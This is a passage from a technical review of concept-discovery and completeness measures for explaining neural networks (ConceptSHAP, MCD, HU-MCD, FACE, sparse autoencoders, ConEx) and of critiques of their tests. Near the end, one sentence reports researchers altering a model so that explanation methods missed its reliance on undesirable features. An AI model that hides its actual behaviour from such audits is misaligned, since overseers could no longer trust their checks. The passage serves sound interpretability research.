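$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell = \pm 1} \big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,o(x) \mid c(x) = \ell\,]\,\big| \cdot P(c(x) = \ell),$$

where $o(x)$ is the network's answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no, and $c(x)$ is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. This is the numerator of the completeness score before subtracting chance, with agreement in place of accuracy.

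The proof relies on $g$ being free to be any function of the concept, so the best rule gives the network's most common answer for each value of the concept. Suppose 40 of 100 pictures show stripes, and the network answers "zebra" for 36 of these and for 6 of the other 60. The best rule is "zebra if there are stripes", which matches the network on 36 + 54 = 90 pictures. If "zebra" counts as 1 and any other answer as −1, the average answer is 0.8 with stripes and −0.8 without, so the formula also gives 1/2 + 1/2 × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.9.

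In this case, counting is enough, so there is no need to train a map. Feng and colleagues conclude that the completeness score measures whether a concept is sufficient for a prediction. Under stronger assumptions, they show that a version of TCAV measures something closer to whether the concept is necessary. For example, being a Persian cat is sufficient for being a feline, but not necessary. Because the formula uses absolute values, a concept that rules out "zebra" can score as highly as one that implies it.

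The theorem covers only one yes-or-no concept, but the same reasoning reveals a problem with the concept values that Yeh and colleagues use. With several concepts and dozens of patches, two pictures rarely have identical values. Some map could therefore label every picture in a finite collection correctly, whatever the concepts are. In the example with 80% accuracy, the score would then be (100 − 10)/(80 − 10), or about 1.29. In practice, limits on $g$ that the definition doesn't mention prevent this. For $g$, Yeh and colleagues use a small network with 500 hidden units and train it by gradual improvement. A larger network might recover more from the same concepts, so scores from different maps are not strictly comparable.

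In their 2022 review, Yeh and colleagues note that even a random direction in the activations carries information about the prediction, so we may learn little about the concepts themselves from a high score. The map $g$ is also much more complex than the simple rule Kumar and Ahuja ask for.

### A stand-in for human meaning

The search adjusts the concept vectors and $g$ at the same time. It maximises the average logarithm of the probability that the restored prediction gives to the correct label, plus a term for interpretability:

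$$R = \lambda_1 \frac{1}{mK}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{p \in T_k} a(p)\cdot c_k \;-\; \lambda_2 \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j \neq k} c_j \cdot c_k$$

The $m$ concept vectors are $c_1$ to $c_m$, and $T_k$ contains the $K$ patches whose activations $a(p)$ are closest to $c_k$. The first half of the formula rewards concepts that lie close to their nearest patches, and the second half penalises concepts that resemble each other. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much interpretability counts compared with completeness.

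The idea is that people learn what a concept means from examples, as a child learns "dog" when someone points out dogs. If the nearest patches are all very close to the concept vector, they are also close to each other, so they should look alike. Yeh and colleagues set $K$ to half the average number of examples per class, or about 270 for their animal pictures.

The formula measures closeness in the network's activations and uses no human judgement. Patches with similar activations may not look similar to people. Even if they do, a set of patches that all show brown ears in front of grass could stand for brown fur, ears or grass.

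For the animal pictures, Yeh and colleagues started with 70 concept vectors and removed near-duplicates, meaning vectors with a similarity above 0.95 to another. Only 53 remained, so the penalty had not kept all the concepts distinct. One likely reason is that the penalty is an average over all 2,415 pairs, so a few nearly identical pairs hardly change it.

The weights for interpretability also had to be a hundred times as large for the animals (10) as for the other experiments (0.1), which Yeh and colleagues explain by saying that the deeper network was harder to optimise. Their general advice gives completeness priority over interpretability, because they recommend the largest weights that still keep the completeness score high, usually above 0.95.

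The interpretability term is needed because complete concepts may not make sense to people. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique, finds the directions along which the activations vary most, without regard to what they mean. Yeh and colleagues prove that under very strict assumptions these directions are the most complete, as measured by a version of the completeness score based on squared errors. One assumption is that the layers after the cut preserve all distances, which real networks don't do. But the proof shows that concepts can be maximally complete without including any direction that people can recognise.

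### Sharing the score among the concepts

Since the completeness score applies to the whole set, Yeh and colleagues need another way to rank single concepts. Their answer, ConceptSHAP, divides the score by means of Shapley values:

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{c_i\}) - \eta(S)\big],$$

where $C$ is the full set of $m$ concepts. In words, the concepts join the set one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the score rises when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. Suppose one concept scores 0.5 alone, another scores 0.3 alone, and both together score 0.9. The concept with 0.5 raises the score by 0.5 if it comes first and by 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is 0.55. The other concept gets 0.35, and the shares add up to 0.9.

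ConceptSHAP is the only way to divide the score that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable concepts get equal shares, a concept that never changes the score gets nothing, and if two scores are combined in a weighted sum, each concept's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in the two scores. In the coin-flip example, every concept gets $1/m$, although the score is zero if any concept is missing.

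A concept's share depends on which other concepts are in the set. If a concept scores 0.8 and the search finds it twice, each copy gets 0.4 and the concept looks half as important, which is a good reason to remove duplicates first. An exact calculation for 53 concepts would require the completeness scores of $2^{53}$ sets, about nine quadrillion, so Yeh and colleagues estimate the shares by regression. Finding the concepts and their shares for the animal pictures took about three hours on a single graphics card.

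The method also computes each concept's share for a single class, using only inputs from that class. A concept can then be important for rabbits and unimportant for whales. Its overall share is the average of its class shares, weighted by class size.

### Five shapes out of fifteen

To test whether the search recovers the right concepts, Yeh and colleagues built 60,000 pictures for which those concepts are known. Each picture contains up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours and places, and each kind has a one-half chance of appearing. Each picture also has 15 yes-or-no labels that depend only on the first five kinds of shape, through rules such as "shape 2 or shape 5". A five-layer network learned the labels with 99.9% accuracy, so the difference between the correct labels and the network's answers hardly matters in this experiment.

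Yeh and colleagues compared their method with PCA, with k-means, which groups patches that have similar activations, and with two versions of Ghorbani and colleagues' method. Each method had to find five concepts. The participants were 20 graduate students who knew some machine learning. For each concept, they saw the ten nearest pictures and chose from a list of all 15 shapes the one these pictures had most in common. Each student tested two methods, so eight students tested each method.

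| Method | Correct shapes found (of 5) | Answers that matched the majority (of 5) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, with patches | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, with image fragments | 2.75 | 4.75 | – |

The last column, which doesn't involve people, shows how accurately a simple threshold on the concept values can tell whether a picture contains the matching shape. Guessing would give about 0.5. Yeh and colleagues found that the other methods failed in different ways, such as returning the same shape twice, mixing two shapes in one concept or picking a shape that had no effect on the labels.

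All eight students who tested the new method identified all five shapes. This shows that a search for completeness can find the concepts a network depends on, and that people can recognise them. But the conditions were favourable, because the method was given the number of concepts to look for, only shapes, colours and positions varied, and the students chose from a list instead of describing the concepts in their own words.

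The experiment also addresses the reviewer's concern about XOR only partly. Five of the 15 labels involve an XOR, such as "either shape 4 or shape 5, but not both". But each of the five shapes also appears in labels with simpler rules, so finding one shape can improve the predictions before all the others are found.

### Heads, grass and grey backgrounds

The experiment on photographs used Animals with Attributes, a collection of 50 animal classes. Yeh and colleagues searched for concepts in Inception-V3, an image classifier that labeled about 90% of the test pictures correctly. Their method had the highest completeness of the methods they compared. A version without the completeness objective did much worse, so the interpretability term does not produce complete concepts by itself.

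Many of the 53 concepts were relevant to several classes. One showed patches of grass and was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Others showed sky or sea, sand, or a grey background like an asphalt road. Such concepts are useful to a developer because they suggest that the network relies partly on where an animal usually appears.

Other concepts were harder to name. In the appendix, Yeh and colleagues describe concept 46 as the front face of cat-like animals, but in the main text they write that antelopes and gorillas share it too, and that these heads are all more rectangular. A reader who had learned the concept as "cat face" would not expect it to matter for a gorilla.

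Yeh and colleagues show only concepts that are important for a class and pass a threshold for closeness to their nearest patches. This makes the examples easier to understand, but the completeness score applies to the full set of 53 concepts. Nobody reported how complete the explanation is when a reader sees only the three best concepts for "rabbit".

A reviewer wanted a test with people on real photographs, and the published paper includes one. Yeh and colleagues used their new method, PCA and k-means, and picked one important concept from each method for each of three animals (squirrels, rabbits and bobcats). Ten participants saw four pictures of each concept and chose which of three more pictures belonged to it, where the other two were random patches from the same class. They chose correctly 73.3% of the time for the new method, 60.0% for k-means and 26.7% for PCA. Guessing would give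 33.3%.

Each percentage is based on 30 answers, of which 22 were correct for the new method and 18 for k-means. A difference of four could easily be due to chance, especially since only three concepts represented each method. The PCA result is more informative. PCA preserves as much of the variation in the activations as possible, yet its concepts did not help participants choose. The test measured only whether participants could recognize the concepts, not whether they could name them or predict what the network would do.

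The study also doesn't show how much the interpretability term helped, because participants saw no concepts from a version without it. K-means also groups similar patches, without searching for completeness, and it came fairly close to completeness-aware discovery.

### Four concepts for film reviews

The last experiment used IMDB film reviews and a network that correctly classified about 90% of them as positive or negative. Four concepts reached a completeness score of 0.97. If guessing gives 50%, the restored predictions must have been right on about 89% of the reviews. Based on these figures alone, the restored predictions could have matched the network's on anywhere from 79% to 99% of the reviews.

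| Concept | Frequent words in the 500 nearest fragments | ConceptSHAP | Average score after adding five fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, ever, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, too, even, never | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | movies, like, love, good | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful, hilarious | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The last column comes from a test in which Yeh and colleagues added five of a concept's nearest fragments to the end of every test review. The average score, where higher means more positive, was 0.516 before the additions. Adding five random sentences as a control lowered it only to 0.498. So the fragments influence the network in the direction their words suggest, and the effect is not just due to the reviews being longer. But phrases full of words like "awful" would probably lower the score however they were found, so the test is not strong evidence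 for the concept vectors in particular.

Concept 2 has a higher ConceptSHAP value than concept 1, although its fragments lower the score much less. This is possible because ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept contributes to accuracy rather than how strongly it moves the output. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps with mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. The four ConceptSHAP values add up to 0.90 instead of 0.97, perhaps because they are estimates.

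Concept 1 is easy to recognise because "worst" occurs 168 times in its 500 nearest fragments. The most frequent word for concept 3, "movies", occurs only 19 times. Yeh and colleagues say that this concept seems to concern the plot, without direct praise or criticism, but one of its nearest fragments is "better than most sequels for tv movies i hate". It is hard to see how a reader would arrive at the same description.

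The high score is also less impressive because the task has only two classes. A network that classifies reviews as positive or negative has to reduce each one to something like a single number, and any concepts that preserve this number are complete. People can understand concepts such as strong criticism, mild criticism and strong praise, but these nearly restate the output. They explain little about how the network handles irony or a review of a good film with a bad ending.

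### When complete concepts make no sense

If concepts have very high completeness scores but make no sense, the network may rely on something hard to explain, as Yeh and colleagues suggest. But the search may instead have found the right information in the wrong form. Suppose a network uses "bed" and "pillow", but the search returns one vector for their sum and another for their difference. Both original values can be calculated from these, so the new vectors are about as complete as the old ones, as long as the threshold and the scaling don't discard too much. But the difference between a bed and a pillow has no name, and its nearest patches might look strange. A user would then mistake an unintelligible description for an unintelligible network. The interpretability term is supposed to prevent such mixtures, but it does not rule them out.

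A high score doesn't show that the network uses the concepts either, because information that merely correlates with the label can also raise the score. The 2022 review describes a way to remove some of these correlations from the concepts, and notes that the remaining concepts can never be fully complete, because the input may contain more information about the label than they do. Removing the correlations makes the explanation more accurate if the network doesn't use them, even though the score falls. But if the network does use them, they belong in the explanation, and the score can't show which is the case.

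## Have later discovery methods found complete concepts that people can name?

Later methods have improved on completeness-aware discovery, but none has produced a nearly complete set in which people can recognise every concept. Some methods make the concepts' contributions add up exactly by counting whatever the concepts miss as an extra term. Others get recognisable concepts by restricting what can become a concept.

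### Concepts with many directions

Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, represent a concept as a subspace instead of a single direction, reasoning that a concept such as a car window varies in more ways than one direction can describe. A direction is a line through the space of activations, while a two-dimensional subspace is a plane. MCD's concepts had 44 dimensions on average in a layer with 2,048.

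MCD works on the last hidden layer of an image classifier, where each position in the picture has a list of activations. A clustering algorithm writes each list as a combination of as few other lists as possible, and groups lists that are used in one another's combinations. PCA then finds the main directions within each group, and these directions span the concept. The residual is whatever is perpendicular to all the concepts.

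After this layer, the network only averages the activations over the picture and computes a weighted sum. The logit for a class, apart from a constant, therefore splits into

$$\phi \cdot w = \sum_{l=1}^{n} \phi^l \cdot w + \phi^{\perp} \cdot w,$$

where $\phi$ is the list of averaged activations, $w$ the class's weights, $\phi^l$ the part of $\phi$ that lies in concept $l$, and $\phi^{\perp}$ the part in the residual.

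In an invented example, a layer has three activations: the concept "livery", the concept "blue lights" and the residual. Their weights for "police van" are 2, 1 and 2.

| Picture | Activations | Livery | Blue lights | Residual | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 2, 1, 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

The sum is exact for both pictures. But the named concepts contribute 4 and 1 in each, so a reader who sees only those can't tell why picture B scores more than twice as high. The 6 is the residual, which is whatever no concept covers, so nobody can show the reader what it consists of. If we removed "blue lights" from the list, its contribution would move into the residual and the sum would still be exact, and if we removed every concept, the residual would be the whole logit.

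Vielhaben and colleagues call this equation a completeness relation. Like universal matching, it is an identity that holds whether the concepts are good or bad. It doesn't make the concepts complete in the sense of Yeh and colleagues, because the concept values alone don't recover the logit.

To measure how much the concepts cover, Vielhaben and colleagues use a separate score,

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{|w^{\perp}|^2}{|w|^2},$$

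where $w^{\perp}$ is the part of the weights that lies in the residual. In the example, this is 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56. The score depends only on the weights, so it is the same for both pictures, although the residual contributes nothing to one logit and more than half of the other. It also isn't comparable with the completeness score from the previous section, which is based on accuracy.

For ten classes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, MCD needed 4.8 concepts on average to reach a score of 0.5, while PCA, which finds single directions, needed 146.7. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that MCD's explanations are far more concise. However, 4.8 concepts of 44 dimensions are roughly 210 directions, so MCD uses more directions than PCA but groups them into fewer concepts, which helps a reader only if each concept has a single meaning.

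There is some reason for doubt. Two equally strong patterns in the same subspace can affect the logit in opposite ways, because the weights may raise it for one direction within the subspace and lower it for another. Vielhaben and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.45 between where a concept is active in a picture and where it raises the logit. Their suggested names for the five police-van concepts are "windows/livery", "livery", "blue lights", "building" and "tires", and the first two overlap.

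The completeness of a short list of concepts also depends on the network. With five concepts for "beach wagon", a ResNet50 reached a score of 0.89, while a second ResNet50 with a newer training procedure reached 0.49. Across the ten classes, 30 concepts covered less of the second network than 3 concepts covered of the first. The two networks have the same design and similar accuracy (80% and 84% on these classes), so a better discovery method may not produce a short explanation for every network.

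Unlike Yeh and colleagues, Vielhaben and colleagues deliberately left out any term that rewards recognisable concepts. They argue that such a term could make a network look more understandable than it is, and they accept that their concepts may confuse people who aren't experts.

### Cutting out whole objects

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) tested MCD on participants, found that its concepts confused them, and developed a version that is easier to understand, HU-MCD. MCD works with a coarse grid of positions, so the regions it highlights are often blocks that cut across objects. HU-MCD first runs 400 pictures of a class through the Segment Anything Model, which divides each picture into objects and parts, and keeps the segments that cover at least 1% of the picture. It then groups the segments by their activations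 and continues like MCD, including the residual.

HU-MCD gets the activations of a single segment by hiding the rest of the picture. It passes a mask through the network along with the picture and discards values that depend only on hidden areas. Filling those areas with grey would add a shape and a colour that the network might respond to. A precisely cut tyre loses its shape if nothing around it is visible, so the first layer also receives a narrow band of the picture around the segment. If a segment covers more than a quarter of the picture, HU-MCD shrinks it so that the outline of a background doesn't reveal the object in front.

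In the study, 41 participants saw a picture with one highlighted region and five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by examples. They chose which concept the region belonged to. They also marked the concepts they recognised and described each in one or two words. The researchers measured how similar the descriptions were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Method | Correct matches | Recognisable concepts | Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | Similarity of descriptions of different concepts |
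|---|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Ghorbani and colleagues | 42.9% | 45.7% | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The differences between HU-MCD and the other methods are large and statistically significant. MCD's main problem was that its concepts resembled each other. Participants recognised half of them, but their descriptions of different concepts were almost as similar as their descriptions of the same concept.

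The percentages of correct matches are harder to interpret on their own because participants could choose up to three of the five concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues put random choice at 20% and excluded participants who scored less, but someone who picked three concepts at random would include the right one 60% of the time. How much this matters depends on how the researchers scored answers with more than one choice. This problem affects all three methods, so it doesn't explain HU-MCD's lead.

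The study tested whether people could recognise and describe concepts, but not whether they could use them to predict the network's output. Participants couldn't recognise about a third of HU-MCD's concepts.

HU-MCD does less well on completeness. On the score MCD uses, it ranged from 0.65 for "airliner" to 0.79 for "police van" and averaged 0.70, with 11 to 20 groups of segments per class. Because the score uses squared lengths, a score of 0.70 means the residual part of the weights is about 55% as long as the whole list of weights ($\sqrt{0.30} \approx 0.55$). The contributions add up to the logit only if this part is included.

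Grobrügge and colleagues also tested faithfulness by hiding or revealing concepts in order of importance and measuring the network's accuracy. HU-MCD did better than Ghorbani and colleagues' method and at least as well as MCD. Grobrügge and colleagues left out the segments closest to the residual, assuming these carry little conceptual meaning. The test therefore shows that the ranking of the concepts makes sense, but not how much the network depends on what the concepts miss.

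HU-MCD's more recognisable concepts come largely from the Segment Anything Model, which learned from outlines that people had drawn. This resembles the hand-marked face parts in the work on interaction concepts, except that a program does the marking. Limiting concepts to segments is still a fairly loose restriction, because a segment can be part of the background. For "tailed frog", HU-MCD found a concept that shows human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs they photograph. But a network can also respond to things without an outline, such as blur or the overall tint of a picture, which are hard to isolate as segments.

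### Keeping the predictions close

*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the network's predictions. It starts from non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations $A$ by the product of two smaller tables, $U$ and $W^\top$. Each row of $W^\top$ is a concept vector, and $U$ lists how much of each concept every input contains. Neither table may contain negative numbers, so the method can only build activations by adding concepts.

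A good approximation of the activations can still give bad predictions. If the weight on one activation is 30, an error of 0.1 moves the logit by 3, which changes the odds about twentyfold. FACE therefore adds a second term:

$$\min_{U, W \geq 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A - UW^\top\|^2 + \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(h(A)\,\|\,h(UW^\top)\big).$$

Here $h$ is the rest of the network, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the restored class probabilities are from the original ones, with 0 meaning they are identical. Unlike the objective of Yeh and colleagues, this one uses the network's output instead of the correct label. The rule for getting from concepts to predictions is also fixed, since it consists of a sum of concept vectors and the network's last layer.

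Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with two older methods, CRAFT and ICE, which factorise activations without the second term. These are the results for 10,000 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-34:

| Method | Error in activations (lower is better) | KL divergence of predictions (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (higher is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
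| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.895 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.537 |

To measure deletion, the researchers removed concepts from the activations, starting with the most important, and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. To measure insertion, they added concepts to empty activations. FACE had the highest deletion and insertion scores on all three image collections and both networks tested, but the worst reconstruction of the activations in this comparison. ICE had the best reconstruction, so judging the methods by that alone would favor it, even though its predictions differed most from the original network's.

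FACE has no residual to make up the difference, so the remaining divergence measures output fidelity. In this comparison, it is only 8% lower than CRAFT's. With MobileNetV2, a smaller network, the divergence fell from 0.400 to 0.221. Bhusal and colleagues cite a theorem that limits how far probabilities can differ at a given divergence. At a divergence of 0.220, a class's probability could be off by up to 0.33 on average, though the actual differences may be much smaller. For four face attributes in CelebA, the divergence was 0.021, which lowers the limit to about 0.10.

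In the examples that Bhusal and colleagues give, FACE's restored predictions always gave the right class, while CRAFT's did so only 40% of the time for pictures of trains. The researchers tested only pictures that the network had classified correctly, so we can't tell from these results whether FACE's concepts would also reproduce the network's mistakes.

FACE's objective does not reward recognisable concepts. Its sparsity score, a Gini index, is 0 if all 25 concepts are equally important and approaches 1 if a single one dominates. A short list is easier to read, but a dominant concept would score very well even if it were unintelligible. Bhusal and colleagues ran no study with people, and they write that the effect of the second term on interpretability remains unexplored.

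Their examples suggest that either answer is possible. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's most important concept showed hair, while FACE's showed facial features. They conclude that the network relies on the face. This is plausible, because older faces and grey hair tend to occur together. If it is true, FACE has revealed something that a more intuitive explanation would have hidden. But "facial features" is a vaguer name than "hair" because it doesn't identify what about the face matters.

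### Thousands of features with automatic labels

Sparse autoencoders are the most widely used way to break a language model's activations down into interpretable units. These units, called features, are concept vectors that the autoencoder learns without labelled examples. According to *DECODE* (2026), sparse autoencoders typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, compared with the 5 to 25 concepts per class of the image methods above.

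For each token, which is a word or part of a word, the encoder turns the model's activations $x$ into feature values $f$. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative values to 0, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. In the version that *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes, training minimises

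$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|.$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second is small if only a few features are active for each token. It includes the length of each feature's direction because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce this term by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the directions to match. Newer versions keep the $k$ largest values and set the rest to 0, and some compare the model's predictions before and after reconstruction, as FACE does.

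The error $x - \hat{x}$ is the residual here. As with MCD, adding it back makes the sum exact, but no feature describes it.

To see how much of the model's behaviour the features preserve, researchers replace the activations with the reconstruction and let the model continue. A common measure, which *ProtSAE* (2025) defines, is the loss recovered,

$$1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{reconstruction}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}},$$

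where CE is the model's average prediction error and "zero" means that all the activations are 0. Suppose the error is 3.0 originally, 3.4 with the reconstruction and 11.0 with zeros. The loss recovered is then 95%, which sounds almost perfect. But an increase of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability than before. The percentage looks good because setting everything to zero wrecks the model.

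The share of variance that the reconstruction explains can be even more misleading. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations. But almost 99.9% of that variance lies along one direction, which comes from a few unusually large activations and is easy to reconstruct. The autoencoders missed 33.0% of the variance in all other directions. Across the models they tested, autoencoders with 64 active features per token left 12% to 33% of this remaining variance unexplained.

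These autoencoders were trained on only 5 million tokens of text and had fairly small dictionaries, so larger ones trained on more text may do better. The gap between the unexplained share outside the main direction and the overall unexplained share is also much smaller for some published autoencoders. In Gemma Scope 2, for example, the first is about 2.1 times the second. When Delisle and Tan removed the main direction before training and added it back afterwards, replacing the activations with the reconstruction harmed the models up to 44% less.

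The reconstruction may keep information that the model can't use. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves guarantees for new readouts fitted to the reconstruction, but notes that these guarantees don't extend to the model's own later layers. Whether a new readout can recover the information is a question of completeness, while whether the later layers can use it is a question of fidelity, so an autoencoder can do well on one and badly on the other.

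A second autoencoder trained on the same model also finds different features. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing them increased the model's prediction error. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. Many of the important features were arbitrary pieces of the main direction. After Delisle and Tan removed that direction, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 recurred in the affected models, but only 44% to 68% of all features did. Even a well-labeled feature may therefore be missing from the next autoencoder.

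Nobody can label a hundred thousand features by hand, so a language model does it. Researchers give it text passages in which a feature is active, and it writes a short description. Another model uses the description to predict whether the feature is active in new passages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used 50 passages with the feature and 50 without. In one test the model made predictions for whole sentences, and in the other only for highlighted words. Labelling and scoring 540 features cost about $50, including $45 for scoring.

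*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) points out that accuracy on such balanced sets can be misleading because most features are inactive most of the time. A label that leads to the right answer for 90% of passages with the feature and 90% of those without it has an accuracy of 90%. But if the feature is active in only one passage out of 1,000, the label will produce about 100 false positives for every passage in which the feature is active, and fewer than 1% of its positive predictions will be right.

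*DECODE* adds that the language models that write the labels often give unfaithful explanations, and that language models also check the labels. In its example, two features are active for arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms, and the label "mathematics" would fit both without distinguishing them.

The scores also measure only how well a language model can use a label to predict a feature's activation. It would take a different test to show whether people could do the same, or could predict the language model's output from the labels.

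### Starting from the names

In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) name concepts before looking for them in pictures. They ask GPT-4o for typical attributes of each class, such as "floppy ears" and "black nose" for a golden retriever. A segmentation program then looks for each attribute in the pictures. They keep an attribute if the program finds it in at least 15% of the pictures of the class and it meets a threshold for covering the object. For ImageNet, this left 3,602 concepts, an average of fewer than four per class.

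ConEx computes a vector for each concept by averaging the activations of 100 segments that show it and subtracting the average for 100 segments that show other concepts. To explain a prediction, ConEx marks where the concept appears in the picture and multiplies the result by a heat map of what matters to the class score. It then hides the concept's region and measures how much the probability of the class falls. This drop determines the concept's weight in the final heat map, which combines all the concepts.

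The names therefore provide the meaning, while the heat map and the hidden regions tie the explanation to the network's output. The design does not ensure that the concepts are complete, because it has no residual and no rule for turning the concept values back into a logit. In ImageNet pictures, the concepts that passed the filter covered 37% of the object on average.

Elisha and colleagues report gains in both faithfulness and understandability. They measure faithfulness mainly by insertion and deletion, which here means revealing or hiding parts of the picture. Kumar and Ahuja object to this kind of test. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, ConEx scored 59.11 for insertion (higher is better) and 8.49 for deletion (lower is better). The best ordinary heat map, which uses no concepts, scored 58.03 and 9.53. When the researchers revealed or hid whole concepts instead, ConEx scored 51.20 and 8.74,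 compared with 48.16 and 9.56 for MCD.

The gain over the best heat map is small, but the concepts do contribute. When Elisha and colleagues combined them with the scores from SHAP, a much weaker heat map, the insertion score rose from 47.54 to 56.99. However, insertion and deletion scores for the final heat map can't be used to check whether the concepts are named correctly, because swapping the labels "beak" and "wing" after the calculation would change neither the heat map nor the scores.

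The researchers also tested ConEx on pictures of artificial birds, from which they can remove a whole part, such as the tail, without leaving a hole in the picture. One of the test's scores, completeness, partly reflects whether the network's prediction stays the same when only the parts that the explanation marks as important remain. ConEx scored 0.78, and the next best method scored 0.76. The researchers gave ConEx the birds' five parts as concepts, so the test doesn't show whether ConEx would have found them on its own.

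To test understandability, Elisha and colleagues gave 58 participants the matching task from the HU-MCD study. Participants chose correctly 72.1% of the time with ConEx, 58.5% with the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, and 34.3% with MCD. They recognised 70.5% of ConEx's concepts. These figures look slightly better than HU-MCD's, but the study did not include HU-MCD. Ghorbani and colleagues' method scored almost 16 points higher here than in the HU-MCD study, so a two-point difference is no evidence that ConEx is easier to understand than HU-MCD.

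In a separate survey, participants rated how well ConEx's concepts fit their class at 8.5 out of 10. The high rating is unsurprising, because GPT-4o had listed these attributes as typical of the class. Such a close fit could even be a weakness, because networks also rely on things that aren't typical of the class. Elisha and colleagues hope that human-aligned concepts will reduce the influence of accidental background features. The concepts may do so in the explanation, but they don't change the network. If the network recognises tailed frogs partly by the hands that hold them, HU-MCD can find the hands, but ConEx probably can't, because hands are not an attribute of a frog and lie outside its outline.

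## Do high completeness scores survive independent tests?

Each team that proposed a concept-discovery method also chose its own test, and Kumar and Ahuja found that nobody had compared the tests. In their paper for the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, they scored seven methods with one simple rule, and none reproduced its network's outputs well. They use "faithfulness" to mean output fidelity, measured on ordinary test images. Their result is damaging for explanations that readers are supposed to add up themselves, but it is weaker evidence against completeness scores, which can be high even when no simple rule works.

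### What a learned map hides

Someone who reads that a picture contains a lot of "livery" and a little "blue lights" still has to combine the two to see why the network answered "police van". Kumar and Ahuja want a simple surrogate because it stands for this mental step. A reader can calculate a weighted sum on paper, but the surrogate in their version of the completeness test is a learned map with about a million weights, which takes about 205 million arithmetic operations per picture. The reader sees only a few concepts, not the weights. A user study then tests the concepts alone, while the completeness score tests them together with the map, so good results on both don't show that people can work out the output from the concepts.

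Kumar and Ahuja also want the surrogate to use everything the explanation shows, including each concept's importance. The completeness score fails this requirement, because swapping the ConceptSHAP shares of two concepts wouldn't change it. Finally, the error should cover all classes, because a person who wants to know why the network chose "leopard" over "jaguar" needs the scores for both.

Kumar and Ahuja level the same criticisms at the test that comes with ICE, which rebuilds the activations from the concept values and passes them through the network's last layer. The charge of complexity is less convincing here. As Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, the last layer is usually linear, so both steps reduce to a weighted sum. If a concept vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the weights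 for a class are (5, 10), their dot product is 3 + 8 = 11, so a concept value of 2 adds 22 to the logit, whether or not anyone rebuilds the activations first. Kumar and Ahuja count about 614,000 operations for the ICE test and 200 for their own, but most of this difference comes from the order of the calculation. However, the ICE test takes its weights from the network, so it can't detect an error in the importances that users see.

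### Tests that delete concepts

Most of the methods in the previous section come with a deletion test, in which accuracy should drop quickly as the most important concepts are deleted. Ghorbani and colleagues delete a concept by painting over its pixels in grey, while Vielhaben and colleagues fill the gap with plausible surroundings. CRAFT sets the concept's value to zero inside the network. CDISCO, which finds concept vectors with a method related to PCA, sets the associated weights to zero in one of its two tests.

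Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows how to delete one concept and nothing else. If the vectors for "bed" and "pillow" overlap, setting "bed" to zero also removes part of "pillow". Averaging over everything that could have been there instead would be more accurate, but it takes a lot of computation. They also object that a network may behave unpredictably on altered inputs, as mentioned in the first section. They cite a case in which researchers changed a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. Explanation methods then failed to detect that the model relied on undesirable features for real inputs.

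Both objections plausibly apply to concepts, but the evidence comes mostly from heat maps and other explanations based on input features. Kumar and Ahuja left deletion tests out of their comparison of measures because they consider the tests unreliable. We therefore don't know how often a deletion test would rank random concepts above good ones.

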